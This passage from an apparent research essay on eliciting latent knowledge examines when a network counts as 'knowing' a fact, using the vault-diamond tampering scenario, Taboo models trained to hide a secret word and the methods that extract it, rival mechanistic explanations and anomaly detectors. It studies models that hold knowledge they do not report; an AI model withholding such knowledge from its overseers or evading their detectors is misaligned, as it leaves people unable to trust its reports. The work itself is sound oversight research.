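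Gekhman and colleagues also asked each model directly whether an answer was true. The probability of "True" ranked answers better than the other observable scores in every setting, and it is the main reason for Llama's small gap. A model's judgments of answers therefore show some knowledge that the answers it writes do not. The remaining gap may be information the model holds but does not use, or the probe may have contributed part of it. To guard against the second possibility, the researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones that the model answers correctly.

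EleutherAI's quirky models are closer to the copying predictor, since they are trained to give wrong answers when "Bob" is in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, probes on the middle layers generalized well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, so the correct answer could be read from the model even when its output contradicted it. The model may still have used the correct answer to produce the wrong one. To accept 12 + 14 = 36, it might first work out 26 and then add 1 to the first digit, in which case an explanation of Bob's answers has to include the correct sum. Or it might apply Bob's rule directly and leave the correct sum unused. A researcher could test this by changing the stored sum and seeing whether Bob's answers change.

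### A secret that the model needs

Information hidden from a model's user can still affect the model's outputs. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it, even if the user guesses it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

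The researchers then tried to recover the words. The table gives the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts that a stronger model wrote to trick it | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after a few turns of the game | 70% |
| Letting another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
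| Five guesses from the words that a middle-to-late layer favors | 75% |
| Five guesses from interpretable features at the same layer | 55% |

The model needs the secret word to produce its hints. If its hints all point to "smile", an explanation that doesn't mention smiling fails to account for them, so under the criterion the model knows the word. An explanation of a narrower behavior, such as declining to name the word when asked, might not have to mention it. Cywiński and colleagues chose this setting partly because the word is easier to find when the model needs it, so their results don't show how well the same methods would find a fact the model doesn't need.

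### One fact in two forms

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes the experiment that comes closest to observing the same information both when a model uses it and when it doesn't. The paper introduces a method for finding what a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives a direction for each word. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "Spanish", the model is ready to say "Spanish" if the context calls for it.

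Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read its instructions. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the language's name showed up inside the model about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap affected only those that required reporting the language or reasoning from it.

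The model does not use the "Spanish" direction when it continues the passage, but the continuation is still in Spanish, so some other part of the network must carry the information about the language. The criterion is about facts, so the model knows the language relative to the continuation. A researcher who had found only the "Spanish" direction and seen that swapping it changed nothing might have concluded that the model didn't know the language.

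Another experiment used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued one of them, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to output. A swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared among those words at twenty places in the prompt, and the model answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". The line breaks depend on the width in both cases, but the model only puts the width into a form it can report when a question requires it.

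For a typical concept, the reportable part accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the activations that represent the concept. The researchers had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing only the reportable part with that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the much larger remainder. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it finds almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the layers, so the model may still represent a concept that the method doesn't find.

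### What to do about the copying predictor

One could accept that the copying predictor doesn't know about the tampering. This keeps the criterion simple and gives a sensible result for the temperature neuron. It also agrees with one of the signs of knowledge from 2021, that the fact must bear on the model's loss. But the vault's owner wants to hear about the tampering whether or not the forecast depends on it. The verdict is also fragile, because adding a single weight from t to the output could make an unused fact count as known. Gekhman and colleagues similarly warn that undisclosed knowledge is a risk if it unexpectedly surfaces.

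Widening the behavior helps when the model uses the fact on other inputs. If the behavior is everything a language model writes in response to every possible prompt, it includes Sonnet's reports about the language and the Taboo hints. But the vault's predictor takes in plans and puts out video, so there may be no prompt that asks about the camera, and no widening can help with the temperature neuron. Asking can also change what the model computes, as the line widths show, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model held the fact in the same form beforehand. The explanation also has to cover the model's entire behavior, when ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. A rare use of t is even easier to leave out of such a large explanation.

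A third option is to count what the model would do after a little more training. This fits the original plan for ELK, in which people train a reporter on top of the predictor. It would also handle the language model that Villuri and colleagues tested, which answered YES to every logic problem until they shifted one number. But with enough training, a model can learn almost any fact, including ones it didn't have before. We would need to limit the training, perhaps to well below what a fresh network would need to learn the fact from the same examples, and whether the model counts as knowing the fact would depend on that limit. The extra training also needs labels, and labels from situations that people understand can't distinguish a reporter that reads t from one that imitates human judgment. Finally, we would be explaining a different network, while the criterion applies to one fixed set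 of weights.

The remaining option is to say that the copying predictor encodes the tampering but doesn't know about it. This separates cases that the criterion lumps together. The Fermat test neither encodes nor knows whether a number is prime, the copying predictor only encodes the tampering, and a predictor whose forecast depends on t both encodes the tampering and knows about it. This option seems to have the fewest drawbacks, but the definition of knowledge would no longer cover everything that ELK is meant to elicit, because the owner wants a reporter that reveals what the predictor encodes.

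"Encodes" would also need a standard. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered meaningless noise at better than chance, so finding a probe that works is too weak a test. The owner could require a very simple probe, or one that beats a probe trained on the plan alone. Both rules would count t as encoded, but the first could miss tampering that the network stores in a complicated form, and the second could miss tampering that is easy to spot in the plan.

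## When several explanations are equally good

The conclusion that the copying predictor doesn't know about the tampering assumes that its forecasts have one best explanation, but they may have several. If two explanations are equally good and only one mentions a fact, no single best explanation can settle whether the model knows it. Under the stricter wording, which requires every good enough explanation to mention the fact, the model doesn't know it. Competing explanations can attribute different steps to the same network, or describe the same steps at different levels, such as atoms or objects.

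### Two accounts of one small network

Exclusive-or is a function of two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, that is true when exactly one of them is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that the two are not both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B is true without A.

A small network with four hidden neurons can do both at once, with true written as 1 and false as 0. Neuron p adds the inputs A and B. Neuron q is 1 only if both inputs are 1, r is 1 only if A is 1 and B is 0, and s is 1 only if B is 1 and A is 0. The output is p − 2q + r + s, and the network answers "yes" if this is above one half.

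| A, B | p | q | r | s | p − 2q | r + s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons p and q still give the right answer on all four inputs if we delete r and s, using "either but not both". If we delete p and q instead, r and s get every answer right by the other method. Each account therefore reproduces the network's answers by itself. Only one of them mentions whether both inputs are true, so under the stricter wording the network doesn't know this. Yet q records it, and if we delete q alone, the network wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are true.

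Causal scrubbing would reject both accounts, because it resamples neurons instead of deleting them. If r and s are taken from a random input, r + s equals 1 in half of the cases. The network then answers "yes" half of the time when A and B are equal, so its accuracy falls to 75 percent. Resampling p and q has the same effect. Only an explanation with all four neurons passes, and by that standard the network does know whether both inputs are true. So what the network knows depends on which test we use to decide that an explanation is good enough.

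Even a single neuron can have two readings. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, x = 2A − 2B + 1 and y = 2B − 2A + 1, with negative results set to 0, and answers "yes" when x + y is above 2.5. This network also computes exclusive-or. Neuron x is 3 when only A is true, 0 when only B is true, and 1 otherwise. With a cutoff between 1 and 3, a high x means "A without B". With a cutoff between 0 and 1, a low x means "B without A". Likewise, a high y means "B without A" and a low y means "A without B". The network therefore has two correct explanations, and the neurons swap roles between them.

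### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rival explanations in trained networks. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. The researchers asked whether explanations are identifiable in the same sense, meaning that only one explanation passes the usual tests of interpretability research. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive-or, which is small enough for a program to try every combination of its parts.

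They searched in two directions. In one search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 remaining pieces, called circuits, that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates fit the activations, much as x fits two different gates above. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

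In the other search, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked that the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

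Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations, but this effect stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

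These totals overstate the problem for the explanation criterion. Méloux and his coauthors count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. The criterion depends on which facts an explanation mentions, and many of the 45,543 interpretations may mention the same ones. Méloux's circuit search also deletes neurons, so it accepts explanations that causal scrubbing would reject. But two different algorithms also passed the replacement test, which is stricter than deletion.

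Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubted that one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They asked whether uniqueness matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different basic quantities. A physicist can use either one, but a definition of knowledge has to determine whether the model knows about each quantity, and the two formulations don't contain the same ones.

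### A mapping that makes any algorithm fit

The replacement test comes from an approach called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some mapping connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Passing this test is stronger evidence than a probe gives. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, but the definition doesn't require that.

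Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under some further assumptions that they consider reasonable:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
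- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can use them to look up the input and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable. When that variable is changed, the mapping can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Since the mapping carries out the algorithm, the network only needs to have different activations for different inputs.

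To test whether such mappings can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives another something, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tried to fit checks the order of the names and then picks one. A flexible mapping fitted this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

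Two restrictions helped. The first was to allow only linear mappings, which fitted nearly perfectly only once the model had finished training, and whose success roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The second was to test the mappings on sentences with names that had not appeared while the researchers were training them, and here flexible mappings failed too. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify either restriction in general. Other research suggests that networks store some concepts in nonlinear form, which a linear mapping would miss, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They conclude that there is no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

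Without a limit on mappings, the explanation criterion would be useless for any predictor that meets these assumptions, because one acceptable explanation of its forecasts would include a step for the diamond and another would not. Kumar's version requires only that there be an explanation starting from the fact, so it would credit every such predictor with knowing about the diamond. The version that requires every good explanation to mention the diamond would credit none of them. The standard for a good explanation therefore has to include a limit on mappings, and the choice of limit affects what the model counts as knowing.

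### A simulator with no diamond in it

Suppose we have settled on a test, and the vault's predictor simulates every atom in the room. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms. The network has activations for their positions but none for the diamond itself. We want to explain why its forecasts for the camera and the pressure plate agree.

One explanation describes the simulation accurately using only atoms, without the word "diamond". Bonds hold the carbon atoms in place from one moment to the next, light scatters off them into the camera, and their weight presses on the plate.

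Another explanation defines a variable, "the diamond is on the pedestal", as a function of the atoms' positions. Both sensors register the diamond if it is there, and neither does otherwise. The network never computes this variable, unlike the shared variable v that the ten sensor predictions copy, so the person writing the explanation has to introduce it. This variable makes the explanation much shorter, because the atom version has to show why the atoms move together, and there are about 5 × 10⁴³ pairs of atoms.

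Christiano and colleagues discussed a similar mismatch in 2021. They imagined an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while people think in terms of solid objects. Someone asks the system whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The system may not represent the chair as a single thing, but Christiano and colleagues thought it ought to answer yes, since people's explanation for why the chair looks the same is that it is the same chair.

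Here the person's explanation of the chair determines which answer is correct. The explanation criterion instead relies on an explanation of the model's own behavior, which in this case could be entirely about fields. The correct answer is still yes, whether or not the model counts as knowing it.

Christiano and his coauthors did not think such a neat physical mismatch was likely. They also imagined a system that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They were most worried about mismatches too messy to describe in terms of higher or lower levels. Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a frog that snaps at a fly represents it as a fly, as food or as a small dark speck.

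### Four readings of "must mention"

Whether the atom simulator knows about the diamond depends on which explanations have to mention it.

| Where the fact has to appear | Does the simulator know the diamond is there? | Does it know where each atom is? |
|---|---|---|
| In every good explanation | No | No |
| In the shortest good explanation | Probably | No |
| In the most detailed explanation | No | Yes, unless the explanation consists only of arithmetic |
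| In the explanation that serves our purpose | Yes, if we ask about the diamond | Yes, if we ask about the atoms |

One option is to say that a model knows a fact only if every good explanation of its predictions mentions it. The simulator then doesn't know about the diamond, because the atom explanation is good and doesn't mention it. But the object explanation is also good and doesn't mention individual atoms, so the simulator doesn't know where the atoms are either, which is strange for a program that only tracks atoms. We could count a fact as mentioned if the explanation implies it, since the atoms' positions imply that the diamond is there. The simulator would then also know everything else the positions imply, such as whether the number of atoms in the diamond is odd.

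One rule is to choose **the shortest explanation**. The object explanation is shorter, so by this rule the simulator knows about the diamond. However, length depends on vocabulary. In a language with no word for diamonds, the explanation would first have to describe the crystal. This adds a fixed amount of length, which hardly matters when the behavior covers many forecasts but can decide a close comparison. The shortest explanation also leaves out whatever the behavior doesn't require. If the pedestal always holds either the diamond or nothing, "there is something on the pedestal" may be enough to explain why the sensors agree.

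We could choose **the most detailed** explanation, which is the atom explanation or something even more detailed. A network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions to numbers, so the most detailed explanation of its forecasts lists those operations one by one. It might include the step "activation 4,012 is 0.37", but no facts about the vault. If we chose this explanation, every network would know only arithmetic, whatever it had learned.

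We could choose the explanation that serves our purpose. The vault's owner asks about the diamond and so chooses the object explanation, while a chemist who wants to find impurities chooses the atom explanation. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the explanation still has to be true of the network. If a predictor copies the last frame of the video, an explanation that depends on the diamond is false of it, whatever our purpose. But with this approach, what a model knows depends on who is asking as well as on its behavior, so two people with different purposes could give opposite answers to "does it know?" and both be right.

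The purpose reading fits ELK best, because the owner's question already determines which concept matters. It won't satisfy anyone who wants a definition to settle what a model knows before anyone asks a question.

### Rules for choosing a level

Philosophers of explanation have proposed rules for choosing a level that don't refer to anyone's purpose. Stephen Yablo, in *Mental Causation* (1992), argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with just enough detail to bring the effect about. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red, and "it was colored" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green triangle.

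If the behavior to be explained is that the predicted video shows a diamond, proportionality rules out the atom explanation, because small shifts in the atoms would not change that behavior but removing the diamond would. If the behavior is the exact brightness of every pixel, small shifts do matter, so the explanation needs finer detail. This dependence on the behavior suits the explanation criterion, which already requires us to state the behavior.

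A glass copy or a hijacked camera would also produce a picture of a diamond. So the cause exactly proportional to the picture is "a diamond, a good copy or a hijacked camera". This is a bad choice for the vault's owner, because it doesn't distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one.

Michael Strevens's rule in *Depth* (2008) avoids this. We start with a complete causal account that implies the event, then remove details or make them vaguer for as long as the account still implies the event. We have to stop before the account combines different kinds of causal process, a requirement he calls cohesion. In the vault, we can replace the exact positions of the atoms with "a stable arrangement that reflects light like this", but we can't add "or a hijacked camera", because a hijacked camera involves a different causal process. The simulator then knows about something very close to the diamond,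 although an atom-by-atom replica would also fit the description.

Applying this rule to a network requires knowing when two computations are the same kind of process. Neither the rule nor Christiano's conjecture about distinguishing mechanisms defines this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behavior. They call the ideal version, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned, the ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. In their account, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

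Many of the rivals that Méloux and his coauthors counted would fail this standard. In the two-neuron network, both readings of x give only "true" or "false", so neither can match x, which takes the values 0, 1 and 3. But the more closely an explanation has to match the activations, the more it resembles the network itself. For the atom simulator, the atom explanation fits the standard better, because the activations are atom positions and don't include the diamond variable.

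Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, which favors the diamond. They say an explanation should be more concise than the data it explains, but add that a zip file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand its contents. In a companion paper, they evaluate interpretability methods by explanatory virtues, the qualities that make an explanation good, such as accuracy and simplicity. The atom explanation is more accurate and the object explanation is simpler, so choosing between them still requires deciding how much each virtue counts.

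In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the level at which a behavior is organized as a hypothesis and testing the levels next to it. They think researchers tend to assume that the right level is whichever one their method happened to give good results at. If one neuron seems to carry a fact, a researcher should check whether the rest of the network still carries it without that neuron. If a pattern across many neurons seems to matter, the researcher should check whether a few of them are enough.

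Hu and colleagues then suggest looking for what stays the same when the conditions or the method change. They cite work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features. Autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different individual features that lie in the same larger subspaces. In other studies, the algorithm stayed roughly the same during training while the parts of the network that carried it out changed.

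We could adapt this to the criterion and say that a model knows whatever appears in the explanations that several independent methods produce. This is easier to satisfy than "every good explanation", because it covers only explanations that someone has found. In both explanations of the atom simulator, the two sensors respond to one shared condition, but one explanation describes it as an arrangement of carbon atoms and the other as a diamond. A match between methods therefore helps show that the model tracks something, but it doesn't settle what to call it.

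### Doing without a best explanation

Kumar raised the problem of rival explanations in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post of November 2022. He imagined two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond on the trusted inputs. In the first, there was a diamond, the cameras worked, and the predictor models the world much as people do. The second traces the forecasts through the predictor's circuits, and might use a concept that resembles a diamond but that people would reject if they understood it. Both explanations could account for the forecasts on every trusted input, but on a new input where the diamond was no longer safe, only the circuit explanation would still account for the forecast.

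Christiano replied that Kumar's first explanation would not count as a heuristic argument, because it isn't enough to assert that the predictor works. The argument has to cover which activations are correlated and why this leads to the forecasts.

Christiano's main answer was that safety doesn't require a single correct explanation, because the detector checks all the sub-explanations that fit the trusted inputs. Some explanations can cover both the trusted inputs and the tampering, as long as another covers only the trusted inputs. He was therefore willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible. He also doubted that Kumar's case could happen, as he had with Varma's example.

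Extra explanations thus have opposite effects on the detector and the definition. Each one gives the detector another chance to catch tampering but also leads to more false alarms. In the four-neuron network, suppose that a third input can switch off r and s, and that this never happened on the trusted inputs. When it happens while only A is true, the network still answers "yes" because of p and q. The explanation based on r and s can't account for this answer, so the detector flags it, although the answer is correct. Under the definition, each additional explanation may leave out another fact, so the model counts as knowing less.

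The sub-explanations also don't include rival explanations at other levels, because removing atoms from an explanation about atoms doesn't turn it into one about a diamond. Christiano mentioned a broader version that covers all explanations, if that can be done without false alarms. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest this would be hard, because their flexible mappings fitted the names used in training but failed on new ones. If such mappings counted as explanations, the detector would flag every sentence with an unfamiliar name.

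We could still build a definition from Christiano's approach. A model would know that two situations differ, relative to a behavior, if some good explanation of the behavior in one situation fails in the other. We would not need to choose a best explanation or a preferred level, because a difference found at any level counts. We could then say that the atom simulator knows that a forecast made after a theft differs from an ordinary one. But this defines only knowledge of a difference, which is less than knowledge of a fact. The owner would learn that something had changed, but not whether it was the diamond, the camera or the lighting.

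## From an internal mechanism to a fact about the world

Learning that something has changed doesn't tell the vault's owner what has changed. To find out, someone has to match a part of the network to a part of the room. A mechanistic explanation might establish that an internal variable, v, drives ten outputs and is high on 90 percent of inputs. These are facts about the network, whereas a claim about what the model knows is about the diamond. The explanation criterion connects them by equating "v is high" with "the diamond is safe", but nothing in the weights labels v as representing the diamond's safety.

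### Two accounts that can come apart

Ramana Kumar's two rival explanations, from the comments under the Alignment Research Center's November 2022 post, differ in what they describe. The world account, that there was a diamond and the cameras worked, hardly describes how the predictor works. The circuit account describes the predictor in detail but is vague about real diamonds, although parts of it may look like a model of a room.

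On a new plan, the owner wants to know whether the world account still holds, but the anomaly detector checks the circuit account. Kumar argued that a purely mechanistic explanation has little or no connection to what people would call the normal reason. A step in the circuit account that looks like object permanence may describe circuits that only acted like object permanence on the trusted inputs. On a new input, the same circuits could produce the same forecast in the same way after the diamond is gone.

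Kumar asked whether ARC was assuming that the explanation would take the form of a world model, and that people could tell it was a good one. Christiano wasn't assuming this, and he didn't expect trained systems to be world models or simulators, or explanations of them to use human concepts.

### An alien notion of object permanence

Vikrant Varma's example, in which a robber exploits the predictor's alien notion of object permanence, is a case of this kind.

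Christiano again replied that one explanation is enough if it covers the trusted inputs and fails on the new one. For Varma's robber to succeed, every explanation of why the predictor expects objects to stay put would also have to account for its forecast during the theft. Christiano did not think this was possible. He asked what had happened in the room to make the diamond look undisturbed, and whether it had an ordinary description, such as a swap or a hijacked camera, or was something for which people have no concept. He also asked what circuit would naturally handle both this event and an untouched diamond. He was willing to accept an example that used made-up physics.

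He also considered the possibility that the diamond would not look undisturbed and the predictor was wrong. This worried him much less, because people could train the predictor on the new data without falling behind a competitor who only wanted power.

We can try to build the case he asked for. Suppose the predictor uses the odd rule that the picture stays the same as long as the total mass on the pedestal does. On the trusted inputs nobody touches the diamond, so the rule always works. Then a robber takes the diamond, which weighs 0.2 grams, and leaves a glass copy of the same weight. The predictor correctly forecasts an unchanged picture.

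Now it matters how the predictor calculates the change in mass. Suppose it has one variable for the mass a plan removes and another for the mass it adds. Both were always 0 on the trusted inputs, so one explanation of the trusted forecasts includes the step "nothing removed, nothing added". During the robbery both variables are 0.2, so the step is false and the detector can flag the plan. Christiano's reply works in this case, although the detector would also flag a cleaner who lifts the diamond to dust it and puts it back.

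Suppose instead that the predictor's input lists only the net change in mass. The robbery and a quiet night then produce the same input, so any explanation that covers one also covers the other. This case fits Varma's description, but the predictor has no hidden knowledge to elicit, because nothing in it differs between the two nights. The Fermat test similarly passes both primes and Carmichael numbers without distinguishing them.

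The copying predictor comes closer to a real counterexample. Its variable t records the tampering, and its usual explanation, that it copies the last frame forward, still applies. But it forecasts a diamond for every plan that starts with one on the screen, so a search that relies on its forecasts doesn't favor plans that tamper. To be dangerous in the way ARC feared, a predictor would have to forecast an empty pedestal after a careless theft and a diamond after a careful one. Part of its computation would then have to respond to how careful the robber was. Christiano bets that some explanation of the trusted forecasts will always fail when that part becomes active.

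### What the reply takes from outside the network

The reply avoids the question of reference in one important way, because nobody has to say which variable stands for the diamond. The detector can flag the glass copy even if no one has worked out that the two variables are masses.

But people have already referred to the diamond in choosing the trusted inputs, which are supposed to be cases where it really stayed in the vault. Suppose half of those inputs involved a swap for a glass copy, and the owner didn't know. The normal reason for the forecast would then include swaps, and the detector would not flag the next swap, even though the predictor's weights might be the same. So whether the mechanism is "normal" depends partly on a fact about the vault that the owner supplies.

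The detector's output is also only a warning. The explanation criterion has to produce a statement such as "the predictor knows the diamond is gone", which requires knowing what the variables stand for. The sensors are the best starting point for working this out, because people installed the camera and the pressure plate and know what they respond to. People can therefore describe a hidden variable by its connections to the sensors, as the two-sensor repair does. However, the description "whatever makes the camera and the plate agree" fits a glass copy of the right weight as well as it fits a diamond.

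### When truth comes cheap

A post on ELK from a logician's point of view takes the problem to its extreme. In logic, an interpretation matches the words of a language to objects in some collection, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if the matching objects are related in the right way. In ELK, the sentences are a human teacher's answers and the objects are parts of the predictor, so a translator maps English words to parts of the predictor.

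If the translator is perfectly honest, it always reports what its dictionary implies, and training adjusts the dictionary until the teacher's answers are true under it. Unlike a person, the predictor can't object to a bad translation, so the teacher's answers are the only constraint on the dictionary.

That constraint can be very weak. A predictor with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible states. A dictionary entry for "the diamond is on the pedestal" must specify which of these states make the sentence true, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to do that. If the teacher says whether the sentence is true in a hundred different states, 2⁹²⁴ entries still fit those answers, and they differ on the other 924 states.

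More answers and a preference for simple dictionaries would remove most of these entries. A dictionary that matches "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs should fail eventually, since eggs and diamonds behave differently. But the translator doesn't need a fixed dictionary. It could work out what the teacher would answer, then make up a dictionary that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network has enough parts for this, but a large network has many. Such a translator would be honest by the definition above and no more useful than the human simulator.

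The post concludes that ELK needs truth under the *intended* interpretation, and that logic doesn't determine which interpretation is intended. Building a reporter that states what is really true in the vault would then mean automating science, while building one that states only what the predictor takes to be true would mean automating the interpretation of networks. The post recommends the second project, which would involve training the reporter on the judgments of interpretability experts and tracing each of the predictor's concepts from the point in training where it first appears. It compares this tracing to how names work, since "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on since.

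Following concepts through training may well help people interpret a network, but the explanation criterion ignores training history, so that history can't be part of the meaning. Under the criterion, two networks with the same weights but different histories know the same things, whereas their concepts could refer to different things if history fixes reference. A reporter that relies on experts would also copy their systematic mistakes, as the post admits, and experts can only label concepts they understand.

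The criterion somewhat limits how freely we can interpret a model's internal variables. An explanation has to be true of the computation, so the variable we call "the diamond" must affect the outputs in the way the explanation requires. An arbitrary dictionary entry will usually fail this test. But the pattern of influences may not determine what a variable is about. Without labels, a model of planets around the sun could be mistaken for an old-fashioned model of an atom.

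### Miasma

The intended interpretation can be unclear even when everyone is trying to find it, because the human concept may be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI system that believes invisible viruses cause the flu, while its overseers believe miasma, or bad air, causes it.

Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers' only explanation for so many cases at once is miasma. Christiano and his coauthors thought the system should say yes if the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Something real produces this pattern of illness, and it is what the overseers have been detecting when they confidently say "miasma". Now suppose a terrorist got the guest list and poisoned everyone on it. The overseers might again conclude that miasma was responsible, but this time the system should say no, because the poisoning matched the usual pattern only by coincidence.

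The word "miasma" gets its meaning from the usual cause of the pattern, much as "the diamond is safe" gets its meaning from the normal reason for the picture. The explanation criterion doesn't produce these answers by itself. An explanation of the system's forecasts would include viruses at the first party and poison at the second, but miasma at neither. If we require the explanation to use the overseers' word, the system doesn't know that miasma was present. If we let "miasma" stand for viruses, the system does know this, but we chose that translation ourselves.

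The translation can also mislead. Overseers who hear that miasma was present may air out the room but let the sick guests go home on a crowded train, where they could infect others. The logician's post gives a milder example. In 1763, people used the word "jade" for what later turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a predictor expects the stone in a vault to change from one mineral into the other, "yes, the jade is still in the vault" is correct in the language of 1763, but the owner may have lost what made the stone valuable.

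Christiano and colleagues would not have counted a mistake about miasma as a failure of an ELK method. The overseers' concept has too little content to give clear answers, and they considered the right behavior here a question for philosophy rather than machine learning. They also could not say precisely how the direct translator should match concepts in the ordinary case. They supposed that the predictor's model and the person's model each have some "real" correspondence to the world, which is why both make good predictions. The right translation would go from the predictor's model to the world, and from there to the person's model. They had no proof that such a translation always exists.

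For concepts with unclear edges, they suggested asking about earlier causes. If an AI system builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But people can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, and whether that plant grew from the seed of another. An ordinary strawberry's history eventually leads back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual, and that nobody disputes was a strawberry plant. This way of settling what people mean relies on events in the world, which an explanation of the network's weights might not include.

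### Beliefs as a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define beliefs and honesty without explaining the network. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others. The diagrams also have nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards.

In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the report doesn't include it. The developers see the same report as the system, so they can check an answer about temperature but not one about sunshine. In the diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, but none runs from sunshine to the reward.

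The formalism uses one model of how the weather really works and another, the system's subjective model, of how the system takes it to work. An answer is truthful if it matches the real weather, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the subjective model, given what the system observes. For example, if the system gives sunshine a probability of 60 percent and rain and fog 20 percent each, the honest answer is "sunshine", even if it is raining.

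The two can differ because the agent lacks information or because its model is wrong. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, he will occasionally make an honest mistake. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes may also honestly overrule a correct call.

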